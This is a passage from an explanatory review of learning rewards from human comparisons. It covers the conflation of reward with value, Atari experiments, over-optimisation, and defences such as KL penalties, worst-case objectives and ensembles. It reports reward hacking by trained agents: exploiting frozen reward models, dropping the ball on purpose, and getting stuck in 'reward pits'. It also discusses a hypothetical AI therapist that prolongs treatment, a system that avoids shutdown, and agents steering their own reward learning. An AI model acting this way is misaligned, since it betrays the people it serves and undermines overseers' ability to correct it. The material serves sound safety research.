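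In the example with β = 0.13, the learned reward is correct for the common state, 2.31 too high for the instrumental goal and 0.15 too low for the terminal goal. The trained policy spends all its time at the instrumental goal, while the best policy spends 1/17 of its time at each goal. The errors therefore raise the trained policy's learned reward relative to the best policy's by (16/17) × 2.31 + (1/17) × 0.15 = 2.18. The trained policy leads by only 0.06 in learned reward, so its true reward is 2.18 − 0.06 = 2.12 lower than the best policy's, a drop from 1.12 to −1.

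This makes the error hard to notice before training. The learned reward is off by an average of 0.14 per step in the states that the best policy visits, but by 2.31, about 16 times as much, in the states that the trained policy visits. Even a developer who knew the true reward would find the reward model nearly correct if they checked it only on competent behaviour.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment as the average size of the reward error over the states and actions that a policy visits. In the example, this measure rises from 0.13 to 2.31 as β goes from 0.12 to 0.13, so it detects the change. But it is based only on what one policy visits, with no comparison to a better policy. An agent that never left the common state would get a perfect score of 0 even though it would achieve nothing.

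The same reasoning gives a threshold for conflation in any environment with finitely many states. Compare the best policy with some other policy. Let Δr be the true average that the agent loses by switching to the other policy, and let ΔV be how much higher the average value of the states it visits becomes. Training prefers the other policy once βΔV exceeds (1 − β)Δr, or

$$\beta > \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta r + \Delta V}.$$

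In the example, Δr is 2.12. The average value is 16.76 for the policy that stays at the instrumental goal and 2.10 for the best policy, which spends most of its time in the common state. ΔV is therefore 14.67, and the threshold is again 0.126.

The formula also implies that if training prefers the other policy, the loss Δr is at most ΔV × β/(1 − β). Slight conflation therefore does serious harm only when values differ by much more than the average rewards at stake. It does so in the example with M = 1,000 because the values of the states differ by about 1,000, while the best possible average reward is about 1.

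### Which environments are at risk

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Because of the first property, even the best policy must spend most of its time in unpromising states. The second property lets the agent spend its time in more promising states by giving up true reward.

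The problem in this example requires both a low chance of leaving the common state and the option to stay at the instrumental goal. If ε is 1, the agent leaves the common state immediately and can reach the terminal goal every third step. With M = 20, even a learned reward that consists entirely of value then produces the best policy, because always moving has an average learned reward of 6.67, compared with 6.33 for staying at the instrumental goal. If ε is still 1/15 but the agent can't stay at the instrumental goal, its only choice is whether to leave the common state, and training favours leaving at every degree of conflation.

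The reward at the instrumental goal determines how much an agent stuck there loses. If that reward were 1 instead of −1, enough conflation would still trap the agent there, but the agent would earn 1 per step, compared with 1.24 for the best policy.

An agent can also visit promising states often without staying in one place, for example by moving back and forth between two of them. Checking for loops with positive learned reward and no true reward would find such cases. However, an agent that maximises its average reward will choose a loop only if the loop earns more learned reward per step than doing the task properly.

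### A therapist and a shutdown command

Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases in which an AI system might face the same incentives. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check their locks. In one common treatment, a therapist exposes the patient to a thought that triggers the compulsion and asks them to resist it for a short time, perhaps a minute. The therapist then gradually lengthens the time.

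Suppose a developer fits a reward model to choices between transcripts of professional therapy sessions. A patient who goes a minute without the behaviour being treated is making progress, so the reward model is likely to reward this. Once the patient is cured, the therapy ends, and a policy acting as the therapist earns no more reward. A policy that maximises the learned reward might therefore keep asking for one-minute abstentions and never build up to the longer ones the patient needs.

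This outcome depends on how the developer sets up training. If a new patient arrives as soon as the last one is cured, the therapist can earn the reward for a cure more often, which weakens the incentive to prolong treatment. If training adds up rewards only within a single session, prolonging treatment over many sessions earns nothing extra. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-intentioned company to notice and fix the problem, but they worry that the system would then find another instrumental goal, which would need another fix.

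The second case is an AI system that avoids being shut down. The usual argument is that a system would do this because staying on is useful for almost any goal. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Marklund and colleagues suggest that conflating reward and value could also lead to this. Suppose a person wants the system to shut down, so steps towards shutdown have a high value. A reward model that conflates the two would reward the steps themselves, and the system might stay on to keep taking them.

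This works only if the system stops receiving reward when it shuts down and the steps beforehand earn a positive learned reward. If training instead treats being off as a state that earns its own reward at every later step, true reward and value are both highest in that state. A conflated reward would be too, so the system would shut down. As in the corridor, the result can depend on how training handles the end of a task and on a constant that comparisons may leave undetermined.

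### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorems assume that the agent cares equally about reward at every future step. Discounting weakens the trap in this example, because an agent at the instrumental goal can collect the terminal reward on its next step and cares less about the long wait that follows. With the learned reward held fixed for each β, the threshold rises from 0.126 to 0.14 for a discount factor of 0.99, to 0.22 for 0.9 and to 0.62 for 0.5. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the threshold from 0.002 to 0.012, which is still small. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that short-sighted agents suffered less from imperfect rewards in their experiments.

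The theorems also assume that training finds the exact best policy for the learned reward. Suppose β is 0.13 and an agent starts by choosing at random whether to move or stay. If it first learns always to leave the common state, its average learned reward rises from 0.68 to 1.25 and its average true reward rises from 0.55 to 1.00. It can then gain only another 0.06 in average learned reward by staying longer and longer at the instrumental goal, which lowers its average true reward to −1. Stopping training early would therefore have been useful. At higher degrees of conflation, the agent gains much more by staying, so stopping in time would be harder.

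Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern, in which true reward first rises and then falls, in many small simulated environments. They found a fall in 19.3% of their experiments. They made their imperfect rewards by blending the true reward with another random reward, not with value, so this figure doesn't estimate how often conflation is harmful. They also propose an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

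The exact mixture of reward and value matters less. What traps the agent is a learned reward for the instrumental goal that is higher than the one for the common state and also satisfies

$$\hat r(\text{instrumental}) > \frac{\hat r(\text{common}) + \varepsilon\,\hat r(\text{terminal})}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With M = 20, ε = 1/15 and the other two rewards correct, any learned reward above 1.25 for the instrumental goal is enough to produce the worst policy, whatever caused the error. If the reward model also doubled the terminal reward to 40, that second error would help by raising the threshold to 2.5.

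The most serious limitation is that Marklund and colleagues proved their first and third theorems only for this environment, and they leave more complex environments to future work. The threshold based on Δr and ΔV applies more widely, but it still requires an exact mixture, and nobody can calculate the threshold for a realistic task without knowing the true reward.

In March 2026, the same three researchers published a broader result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It covers any fixed reward function that scores outcomes, whatever its flaws. The paper gives conditions under which a highly capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount required grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and with the number of safe outcomes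 the reward function must identify for at least one to be achievable.

The main version of that theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the reward for one outcome doesn't help predict the reward for any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward. Neither version explains the three-state example, which has only three rewards to specify and goes wrong because value has distorted them. The March paper also proves that limiting optimisation can help. Even when a reward function can contain only a little information, some combination of a reward function and a limit on optimisation will do better than an agent that knows nothing about the environment or people's wishes. The proof doesn't show how to find that combination.

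### How bad the worst policy is

The word "worst" can make the three-state result sound more alarming than it is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue against using the worst possible outcome as the standard for catastrophe. A capable and malicious agent would bring about that outcome, whereas the usual concern is an agent that pursues the wrong goal and does harm as a side effect.

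They propose first comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful too. To measure how bad the harm is, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The closer the value of the agent's outcome is to this point, the more catastrophic its performance.

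If the three-state environment would remain in the common state without an agent, the average reward would be 0. The trapped agent earns −1, so it is worse than having no agent. We can't tell from the example whether the loss is catastrophic, because the second reference point depends on how uncertain the designer is about the true reward.

The trapped agent ends up in the worst state only because the example has no state worse than the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if one state has both a higher reward and a higher value than another, a conflated reward will also rank it higher. If the environment had a fourth state with a reward of −100 and no better prospects than the common state, a malicious agent would go there and stay, but an agent with a conflated reward would still prefer the instrumental goal.

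## What happens when agents are trained on a conflated reward

In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, conflation is the only thing wrong with the reward. Agents trained on real reward models face several kinds of error at once, so it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments with Atari video games in 2017 and 2018. The researchers hid the score from the agents but could use it afterwards to check how well the agents played after training on the learned rewards.

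### Learned rewards in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven games, using 5,500 comparisons by human contractors for each game. In most games, these agents did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on comparisons by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. In Enduro, they did better than agents trained with the same learning algorithm directly on the score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes other cars, so it rarely scores, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards passing.

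The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same volley went on forever. The early clips showed only unskilled play, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them. Human foresight can't explain this result, because the labels came from the program.

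In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used nine games. Six had appeared in the earlier experiments. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore, and an agent that starts from scratch makes little progress in them. An expert game tester therefore demonstrated each game, and the agent began by imitating the tester. It then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward, while an annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. The fullest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 before this training began and 6,300 during it. In most runs the annotator was again a program that judged clips by the game score, but in some it was a contractor.

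With labels from the program, this combination beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and the agents became better than human players at Pong and Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its score collapsed while the reward it got from the model kept rising.

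The article links to videos of these agents but doesn't describe what they did. Later accounts describe an agent that stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and another that paced beneath a suspect in Private Eye. Montezuma's Revenge wasn't one of the seven games Christiano and colleagues used, though some accounts attribute the ladder behavior to them.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study the same kind of failure in small grid-like tasks and simulated robot control. They point out that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it, which may not reveal whether the reward captures the intended behaviour. Training a new agent from scratch on the learned reward is a stricter test.

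### Which failures came from conflation

People's forecasts probably didn't cause the agent to wait at the top of a ladder, though the behavior looks like conflation because the top of a ladder is worth reaching only for what comes next. Ibarz and colleagues chose each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human labels, so the frozen models almost certainly learned from the program, which only compared scores.

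Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. Their learned rewards closely matched the score over 1,000 steps but matched it less closely over 25, and an agent could exploit the mismatch in games where the exact moment of a reward matters. If the agents in the clips usually scored soon after climbing the ladder, the labels couldn't separate the climb from the score, just as they couldn't separate a run-up from a jump. Enough clips of agents that climb the ladder and then do nothing would correct this.

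The runs with human labels are better evidence of conflation caused by people. Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they looked ahead anyway. In Pong and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This is good advice, since a player has to hit the ball to score, but the resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball on purpose because the restart offered an easy hit.

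Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. They had thought the preference might help in games that are hard to explore.

| Labels | What the agent did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human, Pong and Breakout | Sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit | Conflation: people rewarded hitting the ball as a means of scoring |
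| Human, games that need exploration | Repeated fruitless behaviour in "reward pits" | Conflation: people rewarded promising directions |
| Human, Montezuma's Revenge | Became passive | People punished deaths, which the score doesn't, and made labelling mistakes |
| Probably the program, three games with frozen rewards | Exploited the learned reward while the score fell | Reward credited at the wrong moment, with no new labels to correct it |
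| Program, Pong with early labels only | Played endless volleys | Clips that covered only unskilled play |
| Program, Seaquest | Never brought its submarine to the surface | Reward sizes that comparisons conveyed badly, and too small a penalty for the end of a game |

The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge is hard to classify. Dying hurts a player's prospects, so the penalty for it may be another case of a forecast being learned as a reward. But the contractors may also have thought that a good player shouldn't die, in which case the learned reward matched what they wanted and the score was the wrong standard. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were also mistaken, and simulated mistakes at that rate significantly reduced performance in this game.

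Looking ahead when labeling didn't always hurt performance. In Beamrider, a shooting game, training on human labels produced better play than training on the program's labels, and Ibarz and colleagues think the contractors' implicit shaping was the reason. Over the nine games, human labels were better in one, clearly worse in three and similar in most of the others. Each human condition was run only once, so these comparisons can't establish precisely how often conflation is harmful.

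### What continuing feedback corrects

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. When labelling continued, the annotator saw clips of the exploit as soon as it became a noticeable part of the agent's behaviour, and the next update lowered the exploit's reward. They conclude that keeping a person in the loop is effective at preventing such exploitation in Atari games.

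This works only if the new answers contradict the reward model. Suppose the model gives 0.1 for each step at the top of the ladder, where the true reward is 0. An annotator compares a clip of the agent waiting there for 25 steps with a clip of it waiting somewhere useless, where the learned reward is correctly 0. The totals are 2.5 and 0, so the model predicts that the annotator will choose the ladder 92% of the time. An annotator who judges by the score rates the clips equal, since the agent doesn't score in either. The loss on that answer is 1.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts a tie, so training reduces the learned reward at the top of the ladder.

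If the annotator instead looks ahead and expects an agent on the ladder to earn 2.5 more, the 92% prediction is correct and, as in the corridor, the new answers don't correct the mistake. They would help only if the annotator noticed that the agent never moves on and stopped expecting it to.

The Atari results fit this account, although they don't prove it. The agents that dropped the ball or got stuck in reward pits had learned from people who kept labelling throughout training. But more labels did help in Pong, where agents with 6,800 human labels did significantly better than agents with 3,400.

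Continuing feedback took little time or money in these games. At 750 labels an hour, or about five seconds each, 6,800 labels take about nine hours and cover less than 1% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. However, labellers have to remain available while the agent trains. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labellers, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, with roughly ten days of waiting in total for the agent to produce more. Judging a long document or a large computer program also takes far more than five seconds.

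Feedback can only correct an exploit after the agent has started using it. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as the learned reward rose, even when labelling continued. A temporary drop does no harm in a video game, but it might with a robot or a system that deals with customers. In theory, agents sophisticated enough to plan around their own training pose a further problem. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, or refuse to learn at all. The Atari agents did not plan in this way, since they took the current reward model as given.

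### How training uses a reward error

As in the three-state example, training can move an agent into situations where the learned reward is wrong, even if its average error on the data is low. In the ladder example, suppose a skilled player earns an average true reward of 0.05 per step and spends 1% of its time at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward is again 0.1 too high. The learned reward is correct everywhere else, so its average error on clips of skilled play is 0.001. Skilled play therefore has an average learned reward of 0.051 per step, while waiting at the top of the ladder has a learned reward of 0.1. Training favours waiting, and the agent loses all of the 0.05 per step it could have earned, which is 50 times the average error.

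If skilled players spent only one step in 10,000 at the top of the ladder, the average error would be 0.00001 and the agent would lose just as much. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, mentioned in the first section, proves a general version of this. If the data cover every situation, a low enough average error guarantees a low policy loss. But how low depends on the dataset, and for any error level, however small, there are realistic datasets with which a reward model at that level can still produce a bad policy.

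Conflation makes this worse, because more data about the ladder won't shrink the error while people keep giving it credit for what usually follows.

Language models show a similar divergence between learned and true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) summarises a controlled 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which the learned reward kept improving as the policy moved away from its starting point. The true reward, for which the study substituted a stronger reward model, rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The slightly conflated reward in the three-state example can produce the same curve, but so can any other error that an agent finds easier to exploit than to avoid, so this curve alone isn't evidence of conflation.

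### Errors that do little harm, and errors that help

Some errors in a learned reward hardly matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. This method samples outputs and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

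In the simplest version of their model, each possible output has a score that determines its probability, and training changes the score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y) - \text{average } \hat r\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of output $y$. An output therefore gains quickly if it is both common and better than average. Two kinds of error are mostly harmless as a result. If an output's learned reward is wrong but below the starting average, training generally pushes the output down anyway, which matters only if it was in fact one of the best. And if the policy almost never produces an output, a wrong reward for it has almost no influence.

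The second of these seems to contradict the ladder example, but it holds only for a limited length of training. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a policy trained for long enough can find a rare output with an inflated reward. Conflation also tends to inflate the reward for things that a competent policy does all the time, because they are steps toward success.

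Surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help training. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer half the time, a perfect answer 1% of the time and a useless answer otherwise, with true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12 and the perfect answer's at 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074, about 16 times more slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01. The perfect answer's score then grows at 0.0099, while the mediocre answer's score shrinks.

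Shang and colleagues apply this to tasks where a program checks the answer and developers consider giving partial credit. They find that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt training if the starting policy is noticeably more likely to produce a partly correct output than a fully correct one, which is often when partial credit seems most attractive. Conflation can therefore do damage in a second way, because extra credit for a promising but incomplete solution can keep the policy producing such solutions even if a complete one still has the highest learned reward.

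Partial credit can still be useful. The theory assumes that each update accounts for every possible output, however improbable. Real training relies on samples, and if a model gives a perfect answer once in a million attempts, a developer may never see one to reward. Credit for progress may then be the only signal available, as it nearly was for the Enduro agent. The theory also treats each output as a single action, so it doesn't cover an agent that collects credit repeatedly by going in a loop.

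These results also make the usual test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, less informative. Shang and colleagues devised versions of the test that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than the usual test did, though sometimes still only weakly.

### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers have several ways to limit the damage from a faulty reward during training. The most common is the penalty on drifting from the starting policy. Liu and colleagues give the quantity to maximise as

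$$\text{average } \hat r \;-\; \tau \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, KL is a standard measure of how far the new policy's choices differ from it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting policy in the ladder example is the skilled one, and that it waits one time in ten at the top of the ladder. An agent that always waits there incurs a penalty of τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ, at every step. Waiting beats skilled play by 0.049 in learned reward, so always waiting still scores higher if τ is below about 0.021. A stronger penalty prevents this, but it would equally discourage a real improvement that had the same learned reward and was equally rare under the starting policy.

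Wang and colleagues give a bound that shows what the penalty can achieve. If $h$ is the size of the reward error on an output, then for any positive λ,

$$\text{average } h \text{ under } \pi \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln\big(\text{average } e^{\lambda h} \text{ under } \pi_0\big)\Big].$$

Keeping the policy close to its start therefore keeps the average error from growing much. The last term depends on errors in situations the starting policy already reaches, which the penalty does not reduce. If the starting policy imitates people, it regularly reaches situations that people find promising, so conflation adds to this term from the beginning. If it already spends a lot of time in such situations, staying there longer incurs an even smaller penalty. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* also shows that, even with penalties of this kind, policy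 loss can be high when the average error is low.

### Worst-case objectives

A pessimistic or robust objective takes the learned reward as one possibility among many. The developer considers every reward function within some distance of r̂ and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward is within an average distance ε of r̂ on the data, then the chosen policy satisfies

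$$\text{policy loss} \le 2\varepsilon C,$$

where C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy does something and how often the data contain it. This is useful because C doesn't depend on the strange places a trained policy might go. The data only need to cover good behaviour.

In principle this also protects against conflation. If the data consist of skilled play, waiting on the ladder is 100 times as common under the waiting policy as in the data, so that policy's worst-case reward is 0.1 − 100ε. The worst-case reward for skilled play is 0.051 − ε. With ε at its true value of 0.001, waiting gets 0 and skilled play gets 0.05, so the agent plays properly. An ε about half as large would still be enough.

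However, the developer has to choose the margin ε, and conflation makes it hard to tell how large it should be. Tests on held-out comparisons don't reveal the error, so a developer who relies on them would conclude that hardly any margin is necessary. Wang and colleagues set their starting margin by comparing the reward model with a stronger one. If both models learned from people who look ahead, both will probably overrate the ladder, and the difference between them will understate the error.

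Fresh feedback can weaken this protection. Suppose people judge as many clips of waiting on the ladder as clips of skilled play, and their forecasts agree with the existing reward. The average error on the data is now about 0.05, and neither policy produces its clips more than about twice as often as they appear in the data. The worst-case rewards become 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0 for waiting and 0.051 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.049 for skilled play. Waiting now scores higher, even though the developer has chosen the correct ε, because it is common in the data and so is penalized no more than skilled play.

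Too much pessimism also has a downside. Wang and colleagues compared nine training methods on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the highest improvement a method reached, as measured by a separate reward model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard method without a safeguard against reward error | 1.27 |
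| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, with a deduction for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Worst-case policy loss, the method that Wang and colleagues propose | 1.43 |

Their method considers the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under each possible reward, and minimises the largest such gap. This makes it less conservative than maximising the worst-case reward, which did worst of the nine methods. The benchmark is small, and the winning method is the researchers' own. More importantly for conflation, the judge was itself a learned reward model. If it made the same mistakes as the training reward about what is worth having for its own sake, a method could score better on this test without correcting any of them.

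### Ensembles and self-generated labels

An ensemble is a set of reward models, and the developer distrusts r̂ where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues, for example, fitted each model to a random resample of the same comparisons and averaged the results. An ensemble is a reasonable guard against errors caused by too little data, since different models tend to make different mistakes.

Conflation is a bias that the models in an ensemble share. In the corridor, five models fitted to thousands of comparisons would agree closely and all be wrong by about 2, so neither averaging them nor deducting their disagreement would help. This is an inference from how the models learn, not an experimental result. The benchmark above didn't test it, because it measured all kinds of reward error together. An ensemble might still help indirectly if its members agree about short stops in a promising state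 but disagree about very long ones, which are rare in the data.

Another approach replaces new human labels with labels from the reward model itself. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to estimate the average reward of the policy's answers to each prompt. During training, the reward model sorts new answers into those clearly above and clearly below this average, and an update then pushes the two groups further apart. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six tests from 76.0% to 77.3%, and it keeps the reward model's training data up to date as the policy changes. But if the reward model already overrates promising but unfinished work, the method will tend to label such work as good and reinforce the error.

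## When people's forecasts are wrong

In most of the examples so far, people forecast correctly, and the harm came from rewarding the agent for their forecasts. But a reward model that learns value also learns people's mistaken forecasts. People can be wrong about how the world works or how well the agent will behave. The agent can also mislead them, and training can then make their mistakes worse.

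### Beliefs about how the world works

Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot on a strip of cells, with a treasure towards the right. One clip shows the robot taking two steps right, and another shows it taking one step left. Most people would prefer the first clip. Someone who believes that the strip wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the second. All of them want the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

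In a larger example, a robot should go to the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. That corner earns 1 per step and every other cell earns 0. Two simulated people agree on this, and both expect the robot to get one cell closer on 90% of its steps. But one knows that the walls are solid, and the other believes that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The table shows the value each person would give to some of the cells, calculated as the reward the robot misses before it reaches the corner.

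| Cell | Value if walls are solid | Value if the grid wraps around |
|---|---|---|
| Top right (goal) | 0 | 0 |
| Top left | −4.4 | −1.1 |
| Bottom left | −8.9 | −2.2 |
| Centre | −4.4 | −4.4 |

If these people judged one-step clips by bootstrapped return, the standard method would learn their values as rewards. The values of the person who knows about the walls rise with every step towards the goal, so even a short-sighted agent would reach it. The other person's values have peaks in the wrong corners. A robot in the top left corner would have to cross cells with lower learned rewards to reach the goal. It would stay in the corner forever with a discount factor of 0.7, but would leave with 0.8.

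Assuming that people judge by regret doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, in the four-cell corridor with the dock at cell 3, a person wrongly believes that moving left from cell 0 leads straight to the dock. They then value the four cells at −1, −2, −1 and 0. When the robot is in cell 0, they prefer waiting (an advantage of −1) to moving right (an advantage of −2). If rewards depend only on the cell, a learning algorithm that has a correct model of the corridor and assumes that the person does too can fit this preference only by giving cell 0 at least as much reward per step as the dock. As Marklund and Van Roy point out, the algorithm has then inferred a goal that the person doesn't have.

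Mistaking the advantages for rewards can be safer here than choosing actions by them directly. A policy that always picks the action with the higher advantage would wait in cell 0 forever. A robot that used the same numbers as rewards would go to the dock, because it would lose 1 for every step it waited but only 2 in total by going. The person's false values enter these numbers only as changes from one cell to the next, so they act as potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy even when the potential is a bad guess.

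This works only if people judge a clip by where the robot actually ends up. If they instead judge a push against the left wall by the result they expect, the push scores 0 and the robot will keep pushing. Marklund and Van Roy find that when people judge by regret and have false beliefs about what actions do, none of the three preference models reliably recovers their goal. If people judge by bootstrapped return, fitting reward and value separately can recover their goal despite false beliefs.

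Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether real people's feedback depends on beliefs like these. In their experiment, 211 people, mostly students, helped plan routes for an elf fetching a cookie across a grid with holes in it. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether the description they had read was true.

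People who had read about slippery ground favoured routes that suited it, whether they were choosing between two routes, redrawing one or blocking it with obstacles. The two groups' feedback differed by about one standard deviation. Between a third and just over half of this difference was linked to people's ratings of how likely the elf was to slip. The rest could come from beliefs that this rating missed, or from people taking the instructions as a hint about what to do. If the ground were actually firm, a learner that assumed people knew this could infer that they preferred long routes. However, Shaheen and colleagues didn't fit a reward model to the feedback, and most real misconceptions are subtler than mistaking safe ground for dangerous ground.

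A false belief causes little error in the inferred reward if it hardly changes what people do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. How much this belief changed their behaviour predicted the error in the inferred reward better than how wrong the belief was.

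### Inferring what people believe

A learner could correct for people's mistaken beliefs if it could infer them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this in two stages. They first watch a person attempt tasks with known rewards, and look for a model of the environment in which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. They then use that model to infer the person's reward in a new task. In a simulated grid where the user had the controls mixed up, a standard method failed to learn the reward when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but learned it accurately when given the inferred beliefs.

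Reddy and colleagues also tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the fitted model of their beliefs ran more slowly than the real game. The researchers then used the model to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer steer there. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help. The fitted beliefs were therefore useful, but this part of the study didn't test whether they help to infer a person's reward.

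The method needs several tasks with known rewards. With only one, a person's belief that every action leads straight to the target could explain everything they do.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot, without knowing the rewards in advance. In one simulation, the rater believed that the up and down controls were reversed. The joint estimate was 12.2 from the true rewards on the researchers' distance measure. When they ran the same method but assumed that the rater's beliefs were correct, the distance was 26.7, and the learned rewards moved in the opposite direction from the true ones.

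They also ran a study in which a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could stay dry under an umbrella but might then spill the coffee. Some participants rated a humanoid robot and others a mobile robot without a human shape. Participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, although the researchers had made it less likely to. Participants also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The joint method recovered this preference from their ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs found the opposite. With only 12 usable participants per robot, the study shows that this reversal can happen but not how common it is.

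Estimating both at once also makes it harder to find a unique answer. Someone who steers a robot around a puddle may dislike wet wheels or think the robot will slip. Watching them avoid the same puddle again won't reveal which. Gong and Zhang acknowledge this problem and handle it by assuming which rewards and beliefs are likely. The learner's own model of the environment can be wrong too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives an error bound, part of which is due to that model and remains even when more comparisons are collected.

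### Beliefs about the agent's ability

Someone can understand the world perfectly and still misjudge how the agent will behave. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that may swerve. A person can't tell which road is better from a clip of one successful drive, because they also have to guess how the car will drive after training.

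Suppose the cliff road takes 5 minutes and the detour takes 10, each minute loses 1 point, and a crash loses 100. The cliff road is better if the chance of a crash is below 5%. Someone who expects a 1% chance will prefer it, since it would score −6 on average and the detour scores −10. But if the trained car crashes on one trip in five, the cliff road scores −25 on average. Too little confidence can also cause problems. A reward model fitted to a nervous person's answers may give the cliff road itself a low reward, and continue to penalise it after the car has become good enough to drive it safely.

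Dandekar and colleagues model such judgements by changing the regret account so that people score each action by its advantage under the policy they expect the agent to follow, not under the best policy. For a given set of clips, the ideal belief about the agent's policy is one that leads people to give answers that train the best policy achievable. If the agent can learn any policy and people give unlimited answers without errors, they should assume that it will act optimally, but that assumption can be harmful when the agent is more limited.

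The researchers also prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose a person's estimate of the return from one action in one state differs from the ideal belief by δ. If $J_{\text{ideal}}$ is the expected return of the policy trained on answers from the ideal belief, and $J_{\text{actual}}$ that of the policy trained on the person's answers, then

$$J_{\text{ideal}} - J_{\text{actual}} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

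For δ = 1, the loss is at most 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 100 with a factor of 0.99. The theorem assumes one-step clips, error-free answers, and a policy that chooses separately in each state and follows every answer. The proof also requires the ideal belief to forecast returns accurately, because a belief that only ranked the actions correctly could have values on any scale.

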